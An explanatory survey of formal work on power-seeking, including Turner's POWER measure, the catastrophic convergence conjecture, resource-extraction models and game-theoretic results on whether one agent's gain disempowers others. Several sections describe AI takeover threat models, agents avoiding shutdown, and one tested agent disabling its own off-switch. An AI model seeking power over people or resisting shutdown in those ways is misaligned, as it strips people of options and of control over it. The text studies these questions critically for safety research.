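# Whether and when one agent's gain in power reduces what other agents can attain

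## What it means for one agent's power to cost another its options

Power here has its everyday meaning, the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money gives power because it is useful for many goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because they can achieve few goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a government or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. When one agent gains power, the agents around it may be able to achieve less than before, the same amount, or more.

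Political theorists and economists have long studied this relation. It matters in AI research because Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell each proposed that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power, whatever their final goals. The proposal is a case of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the planet, including its people, into computing equipment to prove a mathematical conjecture. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recount this example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, along with the opposing view that such fears come from treating machines as if they had human drives. Whether agents seek power is a separate question from how their gaining it affects others.

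### States, goals and attainable utility

Much of the formal work describes the world as a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves step by step between situations, called states. In every state the agent picks an action, which determines how likely each next state is. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A reward function gives each state a number and stands for the agent's goal. If the goal is to be in the kitchen, for example, the kitchen might have the number 1 and every other room 0. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.001 if γ is 0.5, and for about 0.90 if γ is 0.99.

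Attainable utility is the most an agent can expect to achieve of a given goal from its present situation if it acts as well as possible. It is the highest expected sum of rewards that any policy can achieve, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. Textbooks call this the optimal value. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call it attainable utility in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

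The utilities an agent can attain for quite different goals often rise and fall together. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine can no longer make any of the products that need the machine. Turner and colleagues looked for this pattern in small grid worlds, where they penalised an agent for changing its own ability to pursue randomly generated goals. Five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, although nobody had told the agent which side effects to avoid. The grids were tiny, and the result leaves open whether one agent's prospects rise and fall with another's, because all the goals were possible goals of a single agent.

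### The formula for POWER

The formal measure of power that recurs in this literature comes from Turner and colleagues, who average attainable utility over many possible goals. They write its name in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's present state, R(s) is the reward for that state under goal R, and V(s, R) is the agent's attainable utility for R, starting from s. The researcher chooses the probability distribution of goals used to compute the average.

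The formula subtracts the present reward because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The fraction in front adjusts for the length of the future. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every later step, the discounted rewards are γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings it back to 1. The result is the reward per future step that the agent could secure, averaged across its possible goals, with nearer steps weighted more heavily.

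Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in a dead end has only one future, so its POWER is the average reward, 1/2. An agent that can either stay put or move to one other state and remain there can choose the higher of two random rewards, which gives it a POWER of 2/3 on average. If the other state always sends the agent straight back, the agent can collect that state's reward only every second step, and its POWER is between these two values, close to 7/12 when γ is near 1.

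Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, computed POWER for an agent on small grids and mazes. On a three-by-three grid, POWER is highest in the centre, from which the agent can reach any cell in at most two steps. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent has the most POWER at the few junctions that are central to the whole maze.

The result depends on the distribution of goals. If the distribution contains only the goal of sitting in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. A reader of Harris's post raised the related doubt that a machine that can only make paperclips might be powerful in the ordinary sense yet score poorly on an average over all goals. Harris replied that such a machine would probably first gather POWER, since resources serve almost any goal, and then use it all up making paperclips. He offered this as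 a hypothesis that small simulations could test.

### What "attainable" assumes about other agents

The best result a single agent can get from a given state in a fixed environment is a definite number. Once a second agent can act, that number depends on what the second agent does. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos gives the example of a team project. How good a result one member can get depends on whether the others carry out that member's every wish, sabotage the work, or pursue their own, partly overlapping aims.

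"Attainable" therefore has three readings. On the best-case reading, the other agent helps as much as it can. On the worst-case reading, it obstructs as much as it can. On the actual-conduct reading, what is attainable is the best the first agent could do in response to what the other agent actually does.

They can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A and B farm neighbouring land, and B wants a large harvest. B can bring in 10 tonnes if A helps, 2 if A obstructs, and 6 given what A actually does. Then A acquires an excavator, which it could use to drain B's wet fields or to divert the stream that B depends on. A actually uses it on its own land and, while doing so, clears a ditch that the two farms share.

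| What A does | B's harvest before | B's harvest after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps as much as it can | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Obstructs as much as it can | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Behaves as it in fact does | 6 | 7 | +1 |

The same gain in A's power raises B's attainable utility on the best-case and actual-conduct readings and lowers it on the worst-case reading. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. If the machine adds to A's abilities without removing any, and changes nothing else, then A can still help or obstruct B in every way it could before, so B's best case cannot get worse and its worst case cannot get better. We would therefore learn very little about A from a proof that its new abilities lower B's worst case. Only the actual-conduct figure could have either risen or fallen, and it depends on A's aims as well as its abilities.

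Stavrianos uses the actual-conduct reading to define POWER in a game. A player's POWER is the most it could get for each goal it might have, averaged over those goals, with the other players' strategies held fixed. Alex Turner, who mentored the project, wrote in a comment under the post that he had first considered the worst-case reading, in which everyone else works against whatever goal the player has, and found it not quite right. He reasoned that what the other players are doing is the relevant situation in a game, just as the current state is in a model with one agent.

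The definition works for any set of strategies, including a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own. But, as another commenter pointed out, one now has to find out what the other players will do, which may be harder than computing the POWER. Because it holds strategies fixed, the definition also leaves out the power to change them. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel leaves the other little choice but to swerve. Turner acknowledged that the definition does not cover this kind of advantage.

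### The choice of baseline

Whether an agent has lost something depends on the baseline, which is the situation its current one is compared with. B now attains 7 tonnes, 1 more than before A had the machine. But if B would have bought the machine had A not done so, and would then have attained 9 tonnes, B has lost 2 compared with that outcome. If B would have attained only 5 tonnes had A never farmed there, because nobody would have shared the work on the ditch, B has gained 2 by that comparison. Each calculation is correct, so a claim of disempowerment, meaning a fall in an agent's power, is incomplete without a stated baseline.

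The choice of baseline affects how artificial agents behave when they are trained to avoid side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) trained agents with a penalty for departing from a baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a toy sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating is irreversible. When the baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken without the agent.

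Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoids both results, but it can miss delayed effects. A vase is still whole when someone puts it on the belt, so the comparison has to include what would happen later in each case. The simplest agent that Turner and colleagues tested did not look ahead in this way, and it failed a task in which it could disable its own off-switch.

Philosophers face the same choice when they define harm. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman describes a patient whose illness gets worse, but more slowly because of a doctor's treatment. The doctor has helped, even though the patient is worse off than before. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a violent man chokes someone, and would have dismembered him had he not held himself back.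 The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, but the choking still harms him. Immerman prefers to ask how the victim would have fared if the man had done nothing to him.

In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) separates whether someone has suffered a harm from whether anyone inflicted it, and defends comparison with the past as a test of the first. On her view, the patient has suffered a harm, but the doctor need not have caused it. Other definitions differ over whether a comparison is enough. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), the outcome must also fall below a default level that varies with the context. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) uses no default level because it holds that a truly comparative definition needs only the difference between what happened and what would have happened.

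The doctor's case has the most practical lesson for gains in power. When much else is changing, as in a growing economy or a drought, comparing other agents' options with those they had before A's gain leads us to credit or blame A for events it had no part in. Comparing them with the options they would have had without the gain avoids this mistake, but we have to guess what those options would have been.

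### Options, welfare and wrongful harm

An agent can attain more with fewer options. The reader who raised the paperclip case with Harris also described the sale of a used car in which buyer and seller would both accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, and the seller can verify it, the seller does best to accept that price. The buyer gets a better bargain by giving up options, while the seller ends up with less money even though it can still do everything it could do before. Counting an agent's options is therefore a poor way to judge what it can attain.

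Welfare, or how well an agent's life actually goes, is a separate matter. B may lose an option it would never have used and fare no worse. In Unruh's example, a professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She has lost some ability and suffered a harm, but she is by no means badly off. Attainable utility also takes the agent's goal as given. An agent that can shape what others want may leave them content with very little, and a measure based on their new goals would show no loss.

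Wrongful harm involves a moral judgement as well. Immerman describes a parent who throws a rock at a dog about to attack a toddler. The parent harms the dog but does what a parent ought to do. A candidate who makes a devastating point in a political debate helps herself and harms her opponent, but few people would say she wronged him. Evidence that A's gain lowered B's attainable utility does not by itself show that B's life went worse or that A did anything wrong.

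### Power to and power over

Political theorists distinguish the power to bring things about from power over other people. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, contrasts the view that all social power comes down to power over others with the view that the core notion is the power to effect outcomes. Gaventa (2020), in *Beyond the Prepositions*, notes that people often frame this old debate as a tension between domination and emancipation. Abizadeh's own scheme, as Kolodny (2023) summarises it in *Partners and Patients*, describes an agent's power as a capacity to effect outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite others. Applying the scheme requires stating who is helping and who is not, which the word "attainable" alone does not specify.

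A's excavator increases A's power to achieve its goals, which is what POWER measures, and also its power over B. Depending on A's conduct, B's harvest used to lie between 2 and 10 tonnes, and it now lies between 0 and 14. The width of that range, which has grown from 8 tonnes to 14, is a rough measure of how much B depends on A. B now harvests 7 tonnes, one more than before, but if A's aims change, that can fall to 0 without any further gain in A's power.

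The question is when one agent's gain in power lowers what other agents can attain, given how the agents actually behave and relative to a stated baseline. The evidence consists of theorems about single agents, proofs about games (including constant-sum games, where one player can gain only what another loses), economic models of trade and conflict, computer simulations, experiments with trained language models, and reports of real incidents. In the proofs, models and simulations, researchers assume how the agents behave or work it out from goals the researchers chose, while in the experiments and incidents the behavior was observed.

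## Theorems about a single agent, and the conjecture built on them

Alex Turner's *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020) proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An optimal policy achieves as much of the agent's goal as any policy can. Turner defines a catastrophe for an agent as an event that destroys its ability to get what it wants, so that its attainable utility collapses. He calls a goal aligned if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent becomes more far-sighted, does what people want. The conjecture is therefore that optimally pursuing other goals would tend to lead an agent to take power and leave people able to attain very little.

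Turner breaks the conjecture into two claims. The first is that as long as humans still control the future, what they can attain in the long run remains reasonably high. The second is that, realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control away only to gain power for its own goal. If both are true, an agent that ruined humanity's prospects would have had to take control, probably for the sake of power. The claims explain why an agent would cause a catastrophe if it caused one, but they do not establish that power-seeking agents usually do.

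Turner allows for exceptions. An agent whose goal is best served by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless. An agent that values harm for its own sake is dangerous whether or not it seeks power, and an AI system that mismanaged a power grid could set off a nuclear war by accident. He also considers only a single intelligent AI system and sets aside the dangers of many operating side by side.

### Ogre and Giant

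The step from seeking power to harming others rests on a story about two imaginary agents, Ogre and Giant. They have identical reward functions, which reward each agent for its own gains in power. They are still not allies, just as two people who each want to drink as much coffee as possible are not allies when coffee is scarce. Most goals Ogre might have require resources, and Giant, which also seeks power, will keep Ogre from using the resources Giant needs. Ogre could achieve a wider range of goals if Giant were gone, so it can gain power by dethroning Giant. As Turner puts it, "they can't both be king." He adds that most agents do not seek power for its own sake, but the reasoning still applies because they usually compete for the same resources.

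The argument works for resources that only one agent can use. A reader of the post summarised it as saying that one agent's gaining a lot of power conflicts with another's because the resources "only exist once". This is true of land and fuel but not of knowledge, since two agents can use the same discovery. A neighbour may also produce things that Ogre needs, and Ogre would lose these by getting rid of the neighbour. Turner's conclusion depends on his assumption that Giant is on balance an obstacle.

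### Objective and value-specific catastrophes

Almost any event is a catastrophe for some goal. If an agent cares only that nobody ever ties a shoelace, the first tied shoelace is what Turner calls a value-specific catastrophe. An asteroid strike is an objective catastrophe, because it destroys the ability of many different agents to get what they want. After the strike, people could not pursue their own values, survive, or achieve an arbitrary goal such as building red cubes. Turner argues that most human catastrophes are objective, since people who still have energy, time, resources and competence can build a good future from many starting points. If he is right, a powerful agent mainly threatens people's general ability to achieve goals, and POWER could measure that loss.

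One commenter objected that the word "catastrophe" hides large differences of degree, since an asteroid would at least end torture, whereas an AI that valued harm could be worse by every human standard. The commenter also suspected that Turner's definition was really about humans losing control, which would happen even if a benevolent AI took charge. Turner replied that a powerful agent that helps people get what they want does not destroy their ability to get it.

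This reply relies on the actual-conduct reading of "attainable", on which an AI could hold nearly all the power while people's attainable utility stayed high. The conjecture's conclusion that others lose therefore needs one premise about how much power agents gather and another about what they do with it. Turner and his colleagues' theorems supply only part of the first premise.

### Counting the goals that favour more options

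Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most goals when nobody knows what the agent's goal will be. As a small example, suppose agent A stands at a fork. Going left leads to a single field, where A would stay for good. Going right leads to two fields, and A could choose either one and stay there. Suppose for now that A is so far-sighted that only the reward in its final field matters.

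A goal might give the three fields different values, such as 9, 5 and 1. There are six ways to assign these values to the fields. The 9 is on the left-hand field in two of them and on one of the right-hand fields in the other four, so going right is optimal for four of the six variants of this goal. Any three different numbers would give the same result.

The general proof swaps the value of the left-hand field with that of one of the right-hand fields. If going left was better before the swap, going right is better after it, and two different goals remain different. Each variant that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so the variants that favour left can never outnumber those that favour right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the variants of a goal, which the side with more options cannot lose. The vote can be a tie, since a goal that gives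 every field the same value has only one variant and favours neither side.

For the swap to work, the right-hand side must contain a copy of the left-hand side, so that after some relabelling of states, the agent could do everything on the right that it could do on the left. If the match is exact, including the states the agent passes through as well as those where it ends up, the result holds for every discount factor. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments are so symmetrical, so they also prove a version for an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future, the limiting case in which γ equals 1. What happens on the way doesn't affect that average, so only the states where the agent could end up, or the cycles it could repeat for ever, have to match.

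The fork also shows how much foresight matters. Let the rewards be independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1 as in the earlier POWER examples, and let A spend one step on the path before it reaches either right-hand field. Write L for the reward in the left-hand field, P for the reward on the path and M for the larger of the two rewards at the end of it. Measured per step, going left is worth L, and going right is worth (1 − γ)P + γM. Because L is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that going right is better equals the average value of going right:

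(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

A completely short-sighted agent looks only at the next step, so it goes right for half of all goals, while a fully far-sighted agent goes right for 2/3 of them. The average best reward, and hence A's POWER, is again 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right. The share of goals and the average reward are both 2/3 only because the rewards are uniform. The tendency to go right becomes stronger with more fields on the right. With n of them, a fully far-sighted agent goes right for n/(n + 1) of all goals, or 99 per cent when n is 99.

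Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to shutdown. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost dies, and the game stays on its final screen for good. A player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. For most reward functions, a far-sighted agent therefore avoids immediate death, even though few of these functions resemble the usual score. If designers represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, avoiding it is likewise optimal for most goals.

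"Most" is used here in a technical sense, with each variant of a goal counted once. Turner and colleagues point out that some variants are more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that designers may still find it hard to choose a reward function that creates no bad incentives to seek power.

### When gaining POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues prove that the move that gains more POWER is not always optimal for more goals.

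Suppose A can walk either to a hilltop or straight to a crossroads. On the hilltop, it can stay or continue to the crossroads. It cannot stop at the crossroads, but it can settle in either of two villages beyond. If A is far-sighted and rewards are uniform as before, its POWER on the hilltop is 3/4, the average of the best of three random rewards. At the crossroads it is 2/3, the average of the best of two. Yet A should walk to the hilltop only if the hilltop has the highest of the three rewards, as it does for 1/3 of goals. For the other 2/3, climbing the hill wastes a step. Turner and colleagues report the same four figures for their own counterexample.

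The mismatch arises because POWER depends on how much A gains for each goal, while the other figure depends only on how many goals favour a move. The hilltop is much better for a minority of goals and slightly worse for the majority. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

The two measures agree at a true fork, where each action leads to its own separate set of final situations and one set contains a copy of the other. Moving towards the larger set at such a fork tends both to increase a far-sighted agent's POWER and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think that these forks are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. Elsewhere, knowing that an agent could reach a more powerful position is not enough to predict that it will.

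### A gate and a second agent

All these results concern what A can reach. We can show what they leave open by adding a gate on the right-hand path at the first fork and a second agent, B. B is also far-sighted and has its own field outside the gate. B's possible goals, like A's, assign independent uniform rewards.

In one version of the story, the gate is locked and only A has a key. If A goes left, B has only its own field. If A goes right, it unlocks the gate and leaves it open, and the fields beyond have room for both agents, so B can choose the best of three. In another version, the gate starts open, but A permanently blocks it by going through. B then has only one field, whereas it could have chosen among three if A had gone left.

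| What A does to the gate by going right | A's POWER if it goes left | A's POWER if it goes right | B's POWER if A goes left | B's POWER if A goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens it for both agents | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Blocks it | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

A has the same choices in both versions, so the theorem applies to both, and going right is optimal for 2/3 of A's goals in each. B gains 1/4 in one version and loses 1/4 in the other because of a fact about the gate that the theorem doesn't use. We could include B's position and property in the description of each state, but B would then be part of A's surroundings, and the theorem would still compare only what A can reach.

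In discussing their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that the optimal policies of far-sighted agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." They present this as an extrapolation, and soon afterwards they write that they "do not yet formally understand if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that they do not argue for this conjecture at length. Turner and colleagues also caution that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power, in part because the policies that systems learn in training are rarely optimal.

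The experiments Turner and colleagues cite on this point concern empowerment, a measure, expressed as mutual information, of how much an agent's actions determine its future states. Agents that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. These agents were trying to change the other player's power. The conjecture concerns the side effects on others' power when an agent pursues an unrelated goal, which might increase or reduce that power.

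### An agent that is indifferent to a region

An earlier model comes closer to the question of harm, because it contains places where other agents could live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step an agent chooses an action in every region and divides its resources among the regions. A resource is anything that makes further actions possible, including energy, matter and technology. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and follows a plan that maximizes the sum of these values.

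An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show when such an agent will change the region anyway. They define a "cheap lunch" as a plan for one region that preserves the resources it requires and at some point yields new ones. They have in mind projects that recover the resources put into them, such as building solar panels.

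If such a plan uses only resources that the agent does not need elsewhere, an indifferent agent loses nothing by carrying it out, so at least one of its optimal plans extracts something from the region. If the new resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, every optimal plan extracts something from the region.

The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent can achieve a value of 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them, and the best and worst states of the region differ in value by only 20 to the agent. The gain of 30 is more than the agent could lose by spoiling the region, so it will take resources there. If the best and worst states differed by 40, the theorem would not apply, and the agent might or might not take them.

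Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a row of cells containing 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it weights some regions more than others. If it gives one region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every cell in that region except perhaps one. If it gives the region some weight, it turns cells into 1s or burns them, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, people who lived there and wanted some other pattern would not get it.

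Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this model to argue against the suggestion that a powerful AI system would ignore humanity because resources are abundant elsewhere. Space may hold far more energy than the Earth, but an agent that can collect both has no reason to collect only one. They note that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre store on the order of 100 million joules more. Anyone who expects the system to leave the Earth alone has to show that taking these resources would use more resources than it would gain.

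The theorems are weaker than this conclusion. They establish only that the agent will take at least one action in the region that produces resources, and such an action need not harm the inhabitants. An agent that put solar panels on unused land, or bought surplus electricity, would satisfy the theorem. In the toy world the inhabitants lose because burning cells is the only source of energy and the damage is permanent. As in the gate example, whether an agent's gain harms others depends on whether the others can also use what it gains, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares settle that in the toy world by the rules they choose.

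They do discuss trade, which other writers had proposed as a reason to expect cooperation. On their account, an agent trades as long as trading yields more than taking by force or other means. They grant that a machine not much more powerful than humanity as a whole may well find trade with humans the easiest way to obtain resources. An agent with a decisive advantage would instead seize resources if doing so yielded far more, unless its goals gave it a reason not to. The prediction of harm thus depends on the agent's strength relative to others and on how much it would lose by taking things from them.

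Several other assumptions also favor this result. The agent knows the consequences of all its actions and finds the best possible plan. Extra resources never leave it worse off. Only the final state counts, and the agent may take as many steps as it likes to get there, so the time spent stripping another region doesn't matter. No one else makes choices in the model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model can handle other agents only if we assume the agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions where they live. The calculation could count the inhabitants' resistance against the agent's gains, but it doesn't represent their goals and plans separately.

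### How far power-seeking can be predicted

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to avoid most of these assumptions about the environment. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events that ends in possible outcomes. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent in a more powerful position can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

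Tarsney then imagines a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but whose utility function comes from an unknown random process. He assumes that this process treats all outcomes alike and excludes no pattern of preferences. He also assumes that the agent almost certainly cares about something. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if, for every such process, a random agent facing two ranked positions is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

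"A wider range of lotteries" can mean several things, and Tarsney proves a result for four of them.

| A gives more power than B if ... | Strongest grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too (inclusion) | Strict |
| A extends B's range of lotteries in every direction (interiority) | Absolute |
| Inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
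| Interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | Strict |

Survival fits the inclusion test fairly well, because a living agent can usually produce whatever would happen after its death by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. An all-purpose resource such as money comes closer to interiority, because it raises the agent's chance of achieving its goals, whatever they are. Tarsney stresses that this is heavily idealised. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, so two positions will rarely satisfy either test exactly.

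Relabelling makes more positions comparable, but it weakens the prediction. In one of Tarsney's examples there are three outcomes, and going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An agent that goes down can choose between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first of these is the lottery from going up with the first two outcomes exchanged, so going down gives more power in the relabelled sense. But only agents who prefer the second outcome to the first would choose the additional lottery, and they would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go up or down.

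Tarsney also proves that no ranking can compare every pair of positions and still make correct predictions for all random agents. With four possible outcomes, an agent in one position might be able to rule out any single outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. In a second position, it might be able to raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Without some knowledge of the agent's goals, we cannot say which position it is more likely to seek.

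This difficulty largely disappears when an agent can obtain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than that for an agent that maximises expected utility, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of dominating everyone else. It may be relatively uninformative about how agents behave in a world where even the strongest have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want.

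Tarsney leaves open how one agent's power affects another's, and notes that power as he defines it is "not inherently rivalrous." He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but each is so deferential that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Given how the others would respond, each friend can bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at the same time.

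The example depends on the friends' willingness to give way. If they wanted different toppings and refused to defer, one could have the power to get a particular pizza only if the others lacked the power to prevent it. Tarsney concludes that power must be at least partly rivalrous among agents who disagree and will not yield, and that an agent seeking power under those conditions will to some extent also seek to disempower others. This supports Turner's claim about Ogre and Giant, but in a narrower set of cases. Even agents who disagree can gain some kinds of power without conflict. For instance, free information never reduces the range of lotteries open to an agent, and one agent can often learn something without stopping another from learning it.

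Tarsney does not prove his claim about agents who disagree, and he calls for formal work on when disempowering others is itself a convergent instrumental goal. Such work requires a model in which the other agents have their own goals and choices, such as the games for which Stavrianos defined POWER.

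## Proofs about games between several agents

In game-theoretic models, every agent has its own goals and choices. A game has a set of players, a list of actions for each, and a payoff for each player that depends on what all of them do. A strategy is a way of choosing an action, possibly at random. A player's best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best reply.

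In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same number, c, whatever the players do. If c is 0, the game is zero-sum. An example is matching pennies, in which A and B each show one side of a coin at the same time. If the sides match, A wins 1 from B, and if they differ, B wins 1 from A.

| | B shows heads | B shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| A shows heads | A gets +1, B gets −1 | A gets −1, B gets +1 |
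| A shows tails | A gets −1, B gets +1 | A gets +1, B gets −1 |

Whichever sides the two players show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, each player picks a side at random, with equal chances.

Players often don't know one another's goals. A Bayesian game represents this by giving each player a type, which here stands for its goal. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, but each player sees only its own type. The players then act at the same time, and each gets a reward that depends on its type and everyone's actions.

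### The theorem on constant-sum games

Stavrianos uses Bayesian games to give his definition of POWER a formula:

POWER(i) = the average over player i's goals t of [the maximum over i's actions a of f(t, a)]

Here f(t, a) is the reward that player i can expect from action a if its goal is t and the other players keep to their strategies. The game lasts only one round, so the formula omits the discount factor and the correction for present reward that appear in the single-agent version.

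In 2021, Stavrianos, working with Turner, gave a short proof that in a constant-sum game, where payoffs always total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. It adds up to exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

| Total POWER ... | Why this holds |
|---|---|
| = the sum over players of the average of the maximum of f(t, a) | This is the definition of POWER. |
| ≥ the sum over players of the average of f(t, a) for the actions they actually take | A player's best action does at least as well as the one it takes. |
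| = the sum over players of their expected rewards | f(t, a) already averages over what the others may want and do. Averaging over the player's own goals and actions as well gives its expected reward. |
| = the expected value of the players' total reward | A sum of averages equals the average of the sum. |
| = c | The total reward is c whatever happens. |

The two sides of the "≥" are equal, and total POWER is exactly c, when every player already does as well as it could for every goal it might have, which is what equilibrium means in a Bayesian game. If any player falls short, the total exceeds c. Stavrianos explains the excess as double counting. The reward a player loses by a mistake counts towards its own POWER, because it could have played better, and also towards the POWER of opponents who could exploit the mistake.

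Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads. A's best reply to heads is heads, B's best reply is tails, and each reply is worth +1. Each player therefore has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, although they cannot both win. Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners playing chess, either of whom could easily win by playing perfectly. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, so every reply is worth 0 and total POWER is 0.

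### Better play and lower POWER

If B shows heads with probability q, A can expect 2q − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2q from showing tails. A's POWER is the larger of these numbers, so it depends only on B's strategy. Stavrianos wrote in reply to a reader that, in general, improving your own play lowers your opponents' POWER but has no effect on yours. For example, if A goes from showing heads 90 per cent of the time to 50 per cent, B's POWER falls from 0.8 to 0 because B can no longer exploit A's bias towards heads. A gains no new ability, and its POWER stays the same.

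Stavrianos suggests that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, in line with the catastrophic convergence conjecture. In matching pennies, this is true only if "smarter" means harder to exploit. Suppose A shows heads 60 per cent of the time and B shows each side half the time, which gives A a POWER of 0 and B a POWER of 0.2. B then notices A's habit and switches to its best reply, always showing tails. This raises B's expected payoff from 0 to 0.2, but A could now win every round by showing tails too, so A's POWER rises to 1. B's smarter choice has increased total POWER from 0.2 to 1.2.

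A reader of the post was uneasy that total POWER could be higher when everyone plays badly, and proposed measuring "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner objected that this would make a quantity look constant when it isn't. He thought ordinary intuitions about power were wrong here.

### What follows between competent opponents

If the players are in equilibrium both before and after a change, and c stays the same, total POWER also stays the same, so any gain for one player equals the combined loss of the others. With only two players, such a gain requires a change in the game itself, because each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium of a two-player constant-sum game.

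For example, suppose A gains a third option in matching pennies that wins 1/2 from B whichever side B shows. A can now guarantee itself 1/2, and B can hold A to that amount by continuing to choose a side at random. A's POWER rises from 0 to 1/2, and B's falls from 0 to −1/2.

With three or more players, the theorem fixes only the other players' combined loss, and some of them may gain. In *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, Demski points out that any two-player game can become part of a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player whose payoff is minus the total of the other two. The original two players could always gain together, and the three-player game would still be zero-sum.

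The two-player theorem also requires the agents' goals to conflict exactly, so that A's reward for any outcome equals a constant c minus B's reward for it. A's goal therefore cannot vary unless B's varies to match. The theorem does not cover two agents whose goals are unrelated.

According to a note at the top of Stavrianos's post on Turner's website, it is a misconception that reward functions specify goals, because reward in training works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system. The theorem can therefore apply to a trained AI system only through the goals that system ends up with, which may differ from the reward used to train it.

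Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, thought the result was obvious, because a player who plays better in a constant-sum game leaves the other players less able to get what they want. He wrote that neither the definition nor the theorem gave him any new insight. Turner replied that he had wrongly expected the players' POWER to have a constant sum under all strategies, and at first did not believe Stavrianos's theorem. He also valued having a proof that used nearly the same measure of power as the single-agent results.

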